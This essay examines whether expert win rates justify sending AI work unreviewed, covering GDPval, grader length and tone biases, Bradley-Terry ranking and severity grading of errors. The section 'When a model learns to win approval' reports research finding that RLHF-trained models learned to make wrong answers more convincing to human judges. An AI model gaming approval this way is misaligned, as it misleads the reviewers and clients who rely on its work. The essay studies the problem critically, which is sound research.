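# Win rates against experts and the errors they hide: which measure should decide when to hand a task to an AI

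## The question: what a win against an expert does and does not tell you

To compare an AI system with professionals, researchers and AI companies often give an expert two pieces of work for the same task, one by the system and one by a professional, and ask which is better. The share of these comparisons that the AI wins is its win rate. How much a high win rate supports handing the task to the AI depends on what happens to the output next, and above all on whether a person reads it before anyone acts on it.

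Suppose an accounting firm answers clients' tax questions by letter. An AI drafts the letters, and a partner reads every draft before it goes out. To test the AI, the firm has outside accountants compare its letters on 100 old questions with letters by the firm's own staff, without knowing which is which. They prefer the AI's letter 60 times, call 10 pairs equal and prefer the staff letter 30 times. Reading drafts takes up much of the partner's week, and the partner now has to decide whether to stop reading them.

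The test is a fair way to find out whose letter is better on a typical tax query, but it doesn't measure how bad the AI's failures are. The graders may have found the 30 losing letters wordy, or two of those letters may have told a client to file in the wrong year, and the tally would be the same. The 60 winning letters may contain serious mistakes too, since a letter with one still wins if the other letter is worse or the grader overlooks the mistake. The test also doesn't identify the bad letters. A partner who knew that three letters in every hundred contain a costly error would still not know which three to read and which 97 to send unread.

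*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what average success rates hide about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Two agents can have the same average even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random. The average also doesn't distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem with expert preference. It reports 26,804 blind comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI answers to a clinical question, along with separate scores for harmlessness. The model clinicians preferred most received a failing harmlessness score in 18% of ratings, compared with 5% for the model in third place. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures cannot rank them by safety, but they do show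 that the model experts prefer most can still fail often.

A similar gap appears in a pilot Utah is running, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to The Next Web (2026), Doctronic's safety benchmark is that its AI matched clinicians' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. That leaves eight mismatches in a thousand plans, and the percentage doesn't show whether those eight were harmless differences of habit, improvements on the clinician's plan or dangerous mistakes.

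### Delegation and review

Delegation means handing a task to an AI so that someone uses its output. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give the word a wider sense, which takes in the transfer of authority and accountability and covers AI systems that delegate to one another. The narrower sense is enough for the partner's problem, provided it comes with a statement of how much checking goes on. There are three levels:

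- Full review: a person checks every output before anyone acts on it, as when a physician approves each prescription renewal that an AI proposes.
- Spot checks: a person checks only a sample, as when a tax partner reads one letter in ten.
- No review: the output goes straight into use, as when a company signs a contract containing an AI's clause that no lawyer has read.

One project can pass through more than one level. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists several safeguards in the Doctronic pilot, including physician review of the AI's output for the first 250 patients. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, assigns every delegated task an autonomy tier that determines what kind of checking the output gets. It also requires that a team be able to take back any task, because organizations under pressure to produce tend to increase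 delegation without later reducing it.

Removing the review can make a reversible task irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and they want tighter controls on irreversible tasks. Once the partner no longer reads every letter, the AI is in effect sending the unread ones, not just drafting them.

A license here means a justified decision to let an AI do a stated task under a stated level of review. For example, a hospital might license an AI to renew blood-pressure prescriptions while a pharmacist checks one in twenty. That license doesn't cover new prescriptions or renewals without any spot checks.

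### Comparisons, baselines and errors

In a pairwise comparison, a grader sees two pieces of work for the same task and says which is better or calls a tie. For example, a litigator might read two unlabelled briefs on the same motion and pick the stronger. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the AI wins, but some reported figures also count ties. The accounting firm's AI has a win rate of 60% if only outright wins count and 70% if ties count too, so the 70% figure overstates how often it beat the accountants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, notes that the public leaderboard for GDPval, OpenAI's test of workplace tasks, reports both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties.

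The expert baseline is the professional's work, or measured performance, against which the AI is compared. An accounting study shows how much the comparison depends on it. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a report from the AI data company Mercor, Barton (2026) gave simplified month-end closing tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They scored about 37% on average, while the model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The study measured accuracy rather than graders' preferences, but the baseline is the point of comparison in both kinds of test.

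The gap is too large to dismiss, but the accountants worked without colleagues to ask or the background knowledge that comes with a job. The tasks were originally written to stump AI models, and overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The task writers expected junior accountants to score only 30% and mid-level ones 55%. The study therefore shows that the model beats junior accountants working alone on intricate file searches. A firm whose staff consult each other and know the client has a different baseline and would have to measure it itself.

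An error profile describes how often a system makes errors, what kind they are, how severe they are, and how easily people notice them. For example, two bookkeeping systems might each get five entries in a hundred wrong, but one misspells suppliers' names, which a clerk spots at once, while the other records loans as income, which nobody spots until the audit.

Errors also divide into commission, which is doing or recommending something wrong, such as prescribing penicillin to a patient with a known allergy to it, and omission, which is leaving out something needed, such as a blood test that the symptoms call for. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) found that omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors in AI advice on medical consultations.

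A tax example in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows why omissions are hard for a reviewer to judge. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that on either date she could exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. It did not mention that she must have lived in the condo for two of the five years before the sale, so she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The omission does no harm if the sale closes on time, but she could lose the exclusion if the sale is delayed past that deadline.

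Everything in that advice is true, so a reviewer who checks each sentence for accuracy would pass it. Only someone who already had the deadline in mind would notice that it was missing. One model, Astra, left the deadline out in all five of its attempts, while another, Opus, included it in all five, so the omission was not a random slip. This is one question about one condo, which is too little to support a broad conclusion. But a firm that sent such letters without reading them could leave out the deadline for every client in Anna's position.

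Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated AI gives 80% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 are correct. But because every diagnosis has the same confidence, the scores don't help a doctor find the 20 or so that are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a system is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

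### Why evaluators count wins

Win rates leave a lot out, but evaluators had decent reasons for choosing them. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but open-ended work has no answer key. There are many good ways to write a letter of advice, for example, and its quality depends partly on structure, tone and relevance to the reader. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses head-to-head expert judgment because its tasks were hard to grade automatically.

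Relative judgments are also usually easier to make than absolute ones. An accountant who can't say whether a letter deserves a seven or an eight out of ten can often say which of two letters she would rather sign. Even so, graders took more than an hour on average for each comparison in the openly published part of GDPval.

A win rate has no built-in ceiling, whereas an accuracy score does. Barton's study was meant to measure how much AI assistance improves accountants' work, but the models alone scored perfectly, which left no room to show improvement. When an AI starts winning nearly every comparison with professionals, evaluators can switch to a stronger opponent, such as a better model, as Patwardhan and colleagues propose. But a win rate is meaningless unless the opponent is named.

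These are good reasons to track progress with win rates. But the serious disagreement is about whether anyone should stop reading the output, and these reasons have little to do with that.

### The dispute

Some people hold that the relevant test for an AI is whether it beats the professional, because the professional is the alternative. The boldest version of this view comes from medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argued that AI alone is likely to outdo both physicians and physicians working with AI in cognitive medical work. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla as a health-technology executive. Their occupations are relevant but don't settle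 whether the argument is correct.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reason that a patient whom the AI does not treat will see a doctor instead, and doctors make mistakes. Their reply, which the physician Robert Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), cites an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They argue that holding the AI to a standard no doctor meets means choosing the larger harm because it is familiar. The same argument applies to having a doctor review the AI's answers, since a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. They point to a study of 461 real patient visits in which, by their account, physicians had the AI's recommendations available and still made worse ones. Wachter thinks they undervalue what else physicians bring to a patient, but concedes that doctors may sometimes get in the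 way.

The other camp holds that whether an AI may act without review should depend on its worst errors. Rabanser and colleagues take this approach from engineering, where the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and good performance otherwise doesn't make up for missing it. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in could make a system look fine even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes mostly benign failures with a few catastrophic ones as a common pattern in AI agents, and a reviewer is there to catch the catastrophic ones.

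Many doctors reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that for now "physicians have to be in the loop." Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state declined. A board member recounts in Deseret News (2026) that the board considered unsupervised AI an unwarranted risk to public health.

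Neither position holds up without comparing the AI's error profile with the professional's. If one conceivable disaster were enough to rule out unreviewed work, no accountant or surgeon could work alone, so the worst-error camp needs to know how often professionals cause disasters. The other camp needs that figure too, because Emanuel and Baker-Butler base their case on the harm done by misdiagnoses and dangerous prescriptions, and a count of which answers graders preferred could not replace that evidence.

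The claim about review is harder to settle, and it is the one that matters most to the accounting firm. The partner is choosing between AI letters that the partner has read and AI letters that nobody has read, but the firm's test compared AI letters with letters by staff. To decide, the firm would have to save a batch of drafts before and after the partner's corrections, and count how many costly errors the partner removed and how many the partner introduced.

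## How a win rate is made, and what is lost at each step

Each win or loss in the accounting firm's tally records one grader's choice between two letters. Better graders with more time would miss fewer errors, but the tally would still leave out how much each error would cost the client.

### What graders respond to

Graders tend to prefer longer answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyzes MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the judges favored it by 2.7 to 1. They favored answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, by the same ratio. These ratios alone don't prove a bias, since a longer answer may also cover more.

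To find out how much length matters, researchers have to change it while holding quality steady. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 attorneys and 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write drafts at three levels by asking for excellent, good or intermediate precision, completeness, judgment and three other qualities. The attorneys chose the higher-level draft in 66.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the higher-level drafts were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-level drafts to reverse which one was longer and had returning attorneys judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the higher-level drafts' advantage over chance was associated with length.

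On that estimate, a better draft with no advantage from its length would win only about 56% of the time. This assumes that being longer helps the better draft as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of the preference for length may be justified, because careful legal work often needs extra words to cover exceptions. Still, if an AI writes longer letters than the firm's staff, much of its lead could come from length. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians also preferred longer answers.

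A confident tone also wins approval and makes errors harder to spot. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers flagged answers they thought contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Crowd workers found errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers found them in 24.6% and 12.5%. By the researchers' count, the assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowd workers flagged them less than a third as often.

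A different group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the answers, and they gave more assertive answers higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). In a related experiment, refusing to answer lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. The researchers' own figures come from only a few dozen answers for each tone, and the cautious answers were shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But these weaknesses don't explain why crowd workers overlooked so many errors in the assertive answers.

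Experts respond to polish too, although they should be better than crowd workers at spotting mistakes in their own field. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert and lay readers chose between passages by trained writers and passages by AI. When the AI worked from examples in its prompt, the two groups' preferences on writing quality differed by 38.7 percentage points. After further training on particular authors' books, the gap shrank to 6.7 points and both groups preferred the AI's writing. Experts had shifted toward the AI by 44.9 points and lay readers by only 12.9, possibly because the training removed clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognize AI text. Removing a cliché improves fiction, but in a tax letter it removes a warning sign without correcting any wrong figures.

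### When a model learns to win approval

Developers also train models on human judgments, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. This can teach a model to exploit the graders' weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known right answers. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

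Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong outputs more convincing. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The judges kept up their effort, spending their full three minutes on the reading questions and slightly longer than before on the programs. They also wrote their own tests for the code, but some faulty programs passed all of them.

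The models were small by today's standards and the time limits were short, so these percentages don't carry over to a partner with an hour and a current model. The researchers also found that training a model on correctness made it mislead people far less. The danger comes from training a model on approval and then measuring its progress by approval, because the win rate can then rise while the number of errors stays the same.

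### Omissions and disagreements

Graders may also have too little time to notice an omission, such as the missing deadline in Anna's tax advice. In *JudgmentBench*, attorneys spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison. In that time they could see which draft was more thorough, but could hardly work out for themselves what both should contain.

Comparing two pieces of work side by side can help a grader notice what one of them omits, but it is weakest when the AI and the professional omit the same thing. If only one letter warns Anna that she must sell her condo by August 2027, even a grader who had forgotten the deadline may notice the difference. If both letters leave it out, nothing in the comparison reminds the grader of it, and one of the letters still wins.

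Experts also disagree about which draft is better. Yang and colleagues found that 66.2% of attorneys' choices matched the majority choice of the other attorneys who judged the same task and the same two quality levels. Some of the disagreement may come from the drafts, since the attorneys usually saw different versions, but a single vote is still a noisy measure.

Pooling votes removes much of that noise. When the researchers combined the votes on each task, the three levels ranked almost in the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. When attorneys instead scored the drafts against detailed checklists written by legal experts, the correlation was only 0.150, and each score took more than twice as long. This is good evidence that pairwise comparison works for ranking drafts. But the intended order reflected how well the researchers had told the model to write, and they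 did not plant serious mistakes to see who would find them. Pooling also doesn't remove biases that graders share. If most graders favor longer drafts, adding more graders makes longer drafts more likely to win.

A majority vote can remove a correct warning. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that qualified graders often disagree because they define the problem or interpret the evidence differently, and that reducing their votes to one verdict discards the minority view. Suppose one of three accountants knows that a letter misses a filing deadline, while the other two find it clear and well organized. The letter wins two to one, even though the losing vote was the more useful one for anyone deciding whether to send such letters unread.

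### From choices to a percentage

To turn the choices into a win rate, evaluators count the wins and decide what to do with the ties. Write X for the quality of the AI's work on a task and Y for the quality of its opponent's work, both as the grader sees them. The usual formula is

win rate = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

The formula adds the probability (P) that the AI's work is better to half the probability of a tie. In the accounting test, that gives 60% plus half of 10%, or 65%.

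How ties are counted matters because graders differ in how readily they call them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, one grader never called a tie and another called one in 25.7% of pairs. Suppose both judge an AI exactly as good as the professional and split their other votes evenly. The first grader gives the AI a win rate of 50% however ties are counted. The second gives it 37% if only wins count, 63% if ties count as wins, and 50% if each tie counts as half a win.

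A win rate also depends on whose work the AI is compared against. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2 on 220 GDPval tasks and had another AI compare its work with that of human experts. GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts who had worked without AI about twice as often as it did experts who had used AI. The comparison with experts who had used AI is more relevant to a firm whose staff already draft with it.

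*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) makes the best theoretical case for the win rate. It sets two conditions that a measure of a model must meet to be justified from preference data alone. The measure must go up when graders are more likely to prefer the model's output, and it must weight each comparison by how often the task, the model's output and the opponent's output occur. The paper proves that only the win rate and close variants of it meet both conditions. The variants may give extra credit for, say, raising the chance of a win from 80% to 90%, but they still depend only on how likely graders are to prefer the output.

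This is a strong argument for using a win rate when votes are all you have. It also means that measuring severity requires something besides votes.

### Why stretching the scale changes nothing

Suppose graders score letters 3 for good, 2 for slightly flawed and 1 for disastrous, always prefer the letter with the higher score, and call equal scores a tie. If the score for a disastrous letter changes from 1 to −500, the order of the three scores stays the same. Every comparison therefore has the same result and the win rate doesn't change, but the average score could be far lower.

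Any change to the scores that keeps their order also leaves the win rate unchanged. If f is a strictly increasing function, then f(X) > f(Y) exactly when X > Y, and f(X) = f(Y) exactly when X = Y, so both terms of the win-rate formula stay the same. But the expected loss, meaning the average harm from errors per piece of work, depends heavily on how far apart the scores are. Two systems with the same win rate can therefore have very different expected losses.

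Imagine two systems, A and B, that each win 80 of 100 comparisons with an expert and lose the other 20. All 20 of A's losing outputs contain a minor error, which costs 1 unit to fix. Of B's losing outputs, 18 contain a minor error and 2 contain a severe one, which costs 500 units. The expert makes a minor error in 30% of outputs and a severe one in 0.2%. Treat these as long-run rates, and assume for now that winning outputs contain no errors.

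| | Wins against the expert | Minor errors per 100 outputs | Severe errors per 100 outputs | Mean error cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| System B | 80% | 18 | 2 | 10.18 |
| Expert | – | 30 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

A's 20 minor errors do 20 units of harm per 100 outputs, or 0.2 per output. B's errors do 18 + 1,000 = 1,018 units per 100 outputs, or 10.18 per output. The expert's errors do an average of 1.3 units per output, 0.3 from minor errors and 1 from severe ones. If nobody reviews the work, replacing the expert with A cuts the harm from errors by about 85%, while replacing the expert with B makes it nearly eight times as great.

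Whether B is safer than the expert depends on how much harm a severe error does. If a severe error did only 5 units of harm, B's mean harm would be 0.28 and the expert's 0.31, so B would be slightly safer. The two are equal at about 6.7 units, and above that the expert is the better choice. B's win rate is 80% in every case, so someone who knows only the win rate can't tell whether B is safer than the expert, even with a million comparisons.

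The calculation so far assumes that winning outputs are free of error. If one in every hundred of A's winning outputs contains a severe error, A's mean cost rises from 0.2 to 4.2, more than three times the expert's. A's mean cost stays below the expert's only if fewer than about one winning output in 360 contains a severe error. Even at that rate, a test with 80 wins would most likely include no such error. The accounting firm would therefore have to check winning letters as well as losing ones for mistakes, and it would need far more letters than its test produced.

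Some researchers then convert win rates into money. Zeinali and colleagues credit an AI with the full value of a task whenever its work wins or ties, and with nothing when it loses. They calculate that value as the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. They describe the rule as conservative because losing work may still be useful, as a report is when it is only less polished than the expert's. But losing work can also do harm, as a letter does when it tells a client to file in the wrong year, and the rule counts that harm as zero. It would give A and B the same value on the same tasks, although B's losses include two that cost 500 units each.

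The votes in their study also came from an AI judge, whose verdicts matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. An AI judge makes it cheap to collect more votes, but more votes can't show how serious an error is if none of them record it.

### Bradley-Terry scores

When there are many systems to compare, evaluators often replace separate win rates with a single score for each system. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives system a a score θₐ and system b a score θ_b, and sets the probability that a beats b at

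P(a beats b) = exp(θₐ) / (exp(θₐ) + exp(θ_b))

Here exp is the exponential function. Two systems with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring system more likely to win. Software then finds the scores that best fit the votes. Evaluators often convert these scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

The software uses only who won each comparison, not by how much. A and B both beat the expert at odds of 4 to 1, so each is rated about 241 Elo points above the expert. The model also predicts that A and B would split comparisons with each other evenly. Like the win rate, the ranking doesn't show B's severe errors.

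Some ranking methods also discard the one kind of vote that indicates absolute quality. On Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, voters can choose either answer, a tie or "both bad." *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) builds a ranking from 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, counting each tie as half a win for both models. It leaves out the "both bad" votes. This is reasonable for a ranking, since such a vote favors neither model, but a firm deciding whether it can send out the answers would be especially interested in those votes.

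Bradley-Terry also assumes that the odds of winning multiply from one pair to the next. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, as in an example by Zhang and Ranganath, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1. The model then requires A to beat C at odds of 3.5 to 1, or about 78% of the time. Real votes need not follow this rule, and they can even go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

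Take three systems that draft tax letters, called P, Q and R, and three graders:

- A grader who likes brevity ranks them P, Q, R.
- A grader who likes caution ranks them Q, R, P.
- A grader who likes completeness ranks them R, P, Q.

Suppose system P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one, so no system is best. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every contest, although each one goes two to one. If P and Q are compared with each other far more often than either is with R, P gets the highest score only because of how the comparisons were scheduled.

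A single ranking can hide real disagreements like these. Moondra and colleagues found that Grok-4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but came last in a ranking based only on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The Bradley-Terry model can also produce a complete ranking from very little evidence. In the votes on Italian creative writing, it ranked four models that had been compared only in two separate pairs, with no votes comparing a model from one pair with a model from the other.

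Bradley-Terry scores give the size of the gap between outputs as well as their order, but that size may not show how much worse a severe error is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain when votes can reveal the strength of a preference. If one judge compared the same two outputs many times, and switched between them more often when they seemed close, the share of votes for each would show how far apart the judge thought they were. Leaderboards, though, combine the votes of many people, each of whom may vote only once.

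In one constructed case, a small minority values one option very highly, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. The groups are sized so that the votes on every pair of options split 50–50. It is then impossible to tell from the votes which option has the highest average value, no matter how many people vote. The same could happen when graders compare tax letters. A few might recognize that one letter avoids a disastrous mistake and strongly prefer it, while the rest slightly prefer a smoother letter.

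Even having a single judge make many comparisons wouldn't solve the problem for severe errors. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 10 units between two scores means the judge picks the worse output about once in 22,000 tries. A gap of 20 units means about once in 485 million. In any test that someone could actually run, both gaps would give the better output a win rate of about 100%.

### The win ratio in medicine

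Medical statisticians have tried to solve a similar problem by building severity into the comparison. Heart trials often combine several kinds of events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, into one outcome. The conventional analysis counts only each patient's first event, so a patient who enters the hospital in March and dies in June counts as an admission. Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced the win ratio so that the death would count as the more serious event. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011), which Pocock co-wrote, is an early account of the method.

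*Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* sets out the rule for a trial of a heart-failure treatment. Statisticians compare every patient who received the treatment with every patient in the control group:

1. The patient who goes longer without dying of cardiovascular disease wins.
2. If neither has died of it during the time that both were in the trial, the patient who goes longer without a hospital admission for heart failure wins.
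3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the pair is a tie.

The win ratio is the treatment group's probability of a win divided by its probability of a loss. A value above 1 favors the treatment.

Supporters like the method because it ranks outcomes in an order that doctors and patients already recognize. *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, a review that defends careful use of the method, argues that the parts of most combined outcomes can be sensibly ranked, for example death, then stroke, then heart attack, then a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Researchers can also include measures such as how far a patient walks in six minutes.

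The order is not always obvious, though. The *REACT SHOCK trial protocol and analysis plan*, for a trial of blood-pressure targets in critically ill patients, ranks eleven outcomes and then repeats the analysis with a different order. Death comes first both times, but ventricular arrhythmia, a dangerous heart rhythm, moves from eighth place to third. An accounting firm would similarly have to decide, for example, whether telling a client to file in the wrong year is worse than sending that client's figures to someone else.

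In *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) object that the win ratio ignores ties and gives each level of the ranking equal weight. A win because one patient lived longer counts as much as a win because one patient stayed out of the hospital longer.

Both objections apply to systems A and B. Suppose the firm compares every output of each system with every output of the expert, judging only by errors. An output without a severe error beats one with a severe error. If both outputs have a severe error or neither does, one without a minor error beats one with a minor error. Otherwise they tie. Suppose also that no output contains both kinds of error and, as before, that the systems' winning outputs contain none.

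A then wins 24.2% of the pairs and loses 14.0%, for a win ratio of 1.73. B wins 24.2% and loses 14.6%, for a win ratio of 1.66. Ranking by severity barely separates the two systems, and it makes B look clearly better than the expert, although B's errors cost nearly eight times as much. The ratio also leaves out ties, which make up more than 60% of the pairs in each comparison.

Severe errors have so little influence because they are rare. They decide only about 2% of the pairs between B and the expert, and each of those pairs counts the same as any other. In a trial where many patients die, deaths decide many more of the pairs, so putting them first makes a larger difference. Rare, severe AI errors are therefore close to the worst case for this method.

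A heart trial also records a death whether or not anyone is comparing patients, while a severe error in a tax letter enters the comparison only if someone finds it. A letter with an undiscovered severe error would therefore beat an otherwise sound letter with a small visible slip. Ranking errors by severity at least forces the firm to search for them and say what kind they are, which a simple vote for the better letter does not.

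To give B's two severe errors their full weight, the firm would have to assign a cost to each level of severity. It could then multiply the cost of each kind of error by how often it occurs, as in the table above, and compare the AI with its own staff directly, without pairing the letters.

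## Evaluations of professional work: preferred, acceptable and usable are different results

OpenAI has already done part of what the accounting firm would need to do. In GDPval, its test of workplace tasks, experts compared AI work with professionals' work, and other experts then graded how bad one model's losing work was. These severity grades appear only in an appendix, but they are more relevant than the win rates to deciding whether someone should review an AI's work.

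### How GDPval works

The full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build tasks from their own past work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work the professional produced. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii writes an illustrated guide for colleagues on handling reservations.

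The win rates come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, five for each occupation. Experts in the occupation judged the pairs blind, although they could sometimes guess which work was the AI's because Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts took over an hour per comparison, while the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* took about two minutes. The extra time gave the experts a much better chance of finding a wrong figure or a missing clause.

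Even with that much time, the experts often disagreed. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Graders flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. To reduce the noise, OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, for nine comparisons per task.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original 2025 test, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. It led on every type of file, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, except plain text, where GPT-5 did best. The format may not be the cause, because the text tasks also tend to come from different occupations. Still, a firm that sends plain-text letters could have picked the wrong model by looking only at the overall figure.

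The win rate depended partly on things that had little to do with whether the work was correct. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers prompted the model to inspect its pages and check its work, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Part of that gain may have come from more careful checking of the content. But a client can see a black square at a glance, so the squares give a partner little reason to read every letter.

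The tasks also come with fuller instructions than much office work does. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. When a partner forwards a client's two-line email to an AI, the prompt is closer to the shortened version.

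### The scores since 2025

Newer models have exceeded the 47.6% figure. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched in December 2025, did particularly well on a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law, accounting and finance. In a 2026 update on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%, again counting ties, and several models above 50%. The highest figure so far is 84.9% for GPT-5.5, from *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a page that collects benchmark results. The page does not specify whether ties count, so it is weaker evidence than the other two sources.

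OpenAI then left GDPval out of its September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists other tests of professional work, including OpenAI's own design tasks, on which Astra scored 50.0%, and data-science tasks, on which it scored 40.9%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls the omission odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and GDPval is OpenAI's own test of such work.

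Other testers can still use the published tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Astra on them and found that Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The number of turns measures efficiency, but a firm deciding whether to review the work would need to know what the work contained.

### What GPT-5's losing work contained

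The appendix on severity covers only GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which its work had lost to the professional's and asked other experts in the occupation to put the work into one of four categories:

- Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong, for example a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer.
- Bad: unfit for use but not dangerous, for example an incoherent or irrelevant answer.
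- Acceptable but subpar: usable, though the professional's work was stronger.
- Better than the professional's: the new grader disagreed with the original verdict.

The new graders rated about 48% of the losing work as acceptable but subpar and thought another 23% was better than the professional's after all. About 26% was bad and 3% was catastrophic. Most of the work that lost was therefore good enough to use, so counting every loss as a failure would greatly underestimate how often the model produces usable work.

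A firm would want to know how often GPT-5 did catastrophic work across all tasks, not just among its losses. The paper gives a win rate of 39.0% for GPT-5 in its analysis of time and cost, but it is unclear whether that figure includes ties. Either way, GPT-5 lost at most 61 comparisons in every 100. Multiplying 61 by each share gives a rough ceiling on what the losses contributed:

| Second grade | Share of losing work | Per 100 comparisons, at most |
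|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3% | 1.8 |
| Bad | 26% | 16 |
| Acceptable but subpar | 48% | 29 |
| Better than the professional's | 23% | 14 |

This assumes that the regraded tasks are typical of all GPT-5's losses. If 10 of the 100 comparisons were ties, in addition to the 39 wins, GPT-5 lost only 51, and the estimated number of catastrophic failures falls to about 1.5.

Nobody graded the severity of errors in the GPT-5 work that won or tied, so we can't conclude that GPT-5 did catastrophic work less than 2% of the time. The overall rate would be at most 1.8% if that work contained no catastrophic errors, and 3% if it contained them as often as the losing work did. The true rate is probably between the two, since a grader who spots a dangerous mistake will usually vote against the work. But a mistake that looks right to the first grader helps the work win, so the true rate could be higher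 than 3%.

Regrading only the losses also skews the results in GPT-5's favor, because it corrects only the mistakes that hurt the model. The new graders overturned 23% of the losses, and with agreement at only 71%, they would surely have overturned some of the wins if they had regraded those. Adding the 14 overturned losses to GPT-5's win rate without regrading the wins too would be a mistake.

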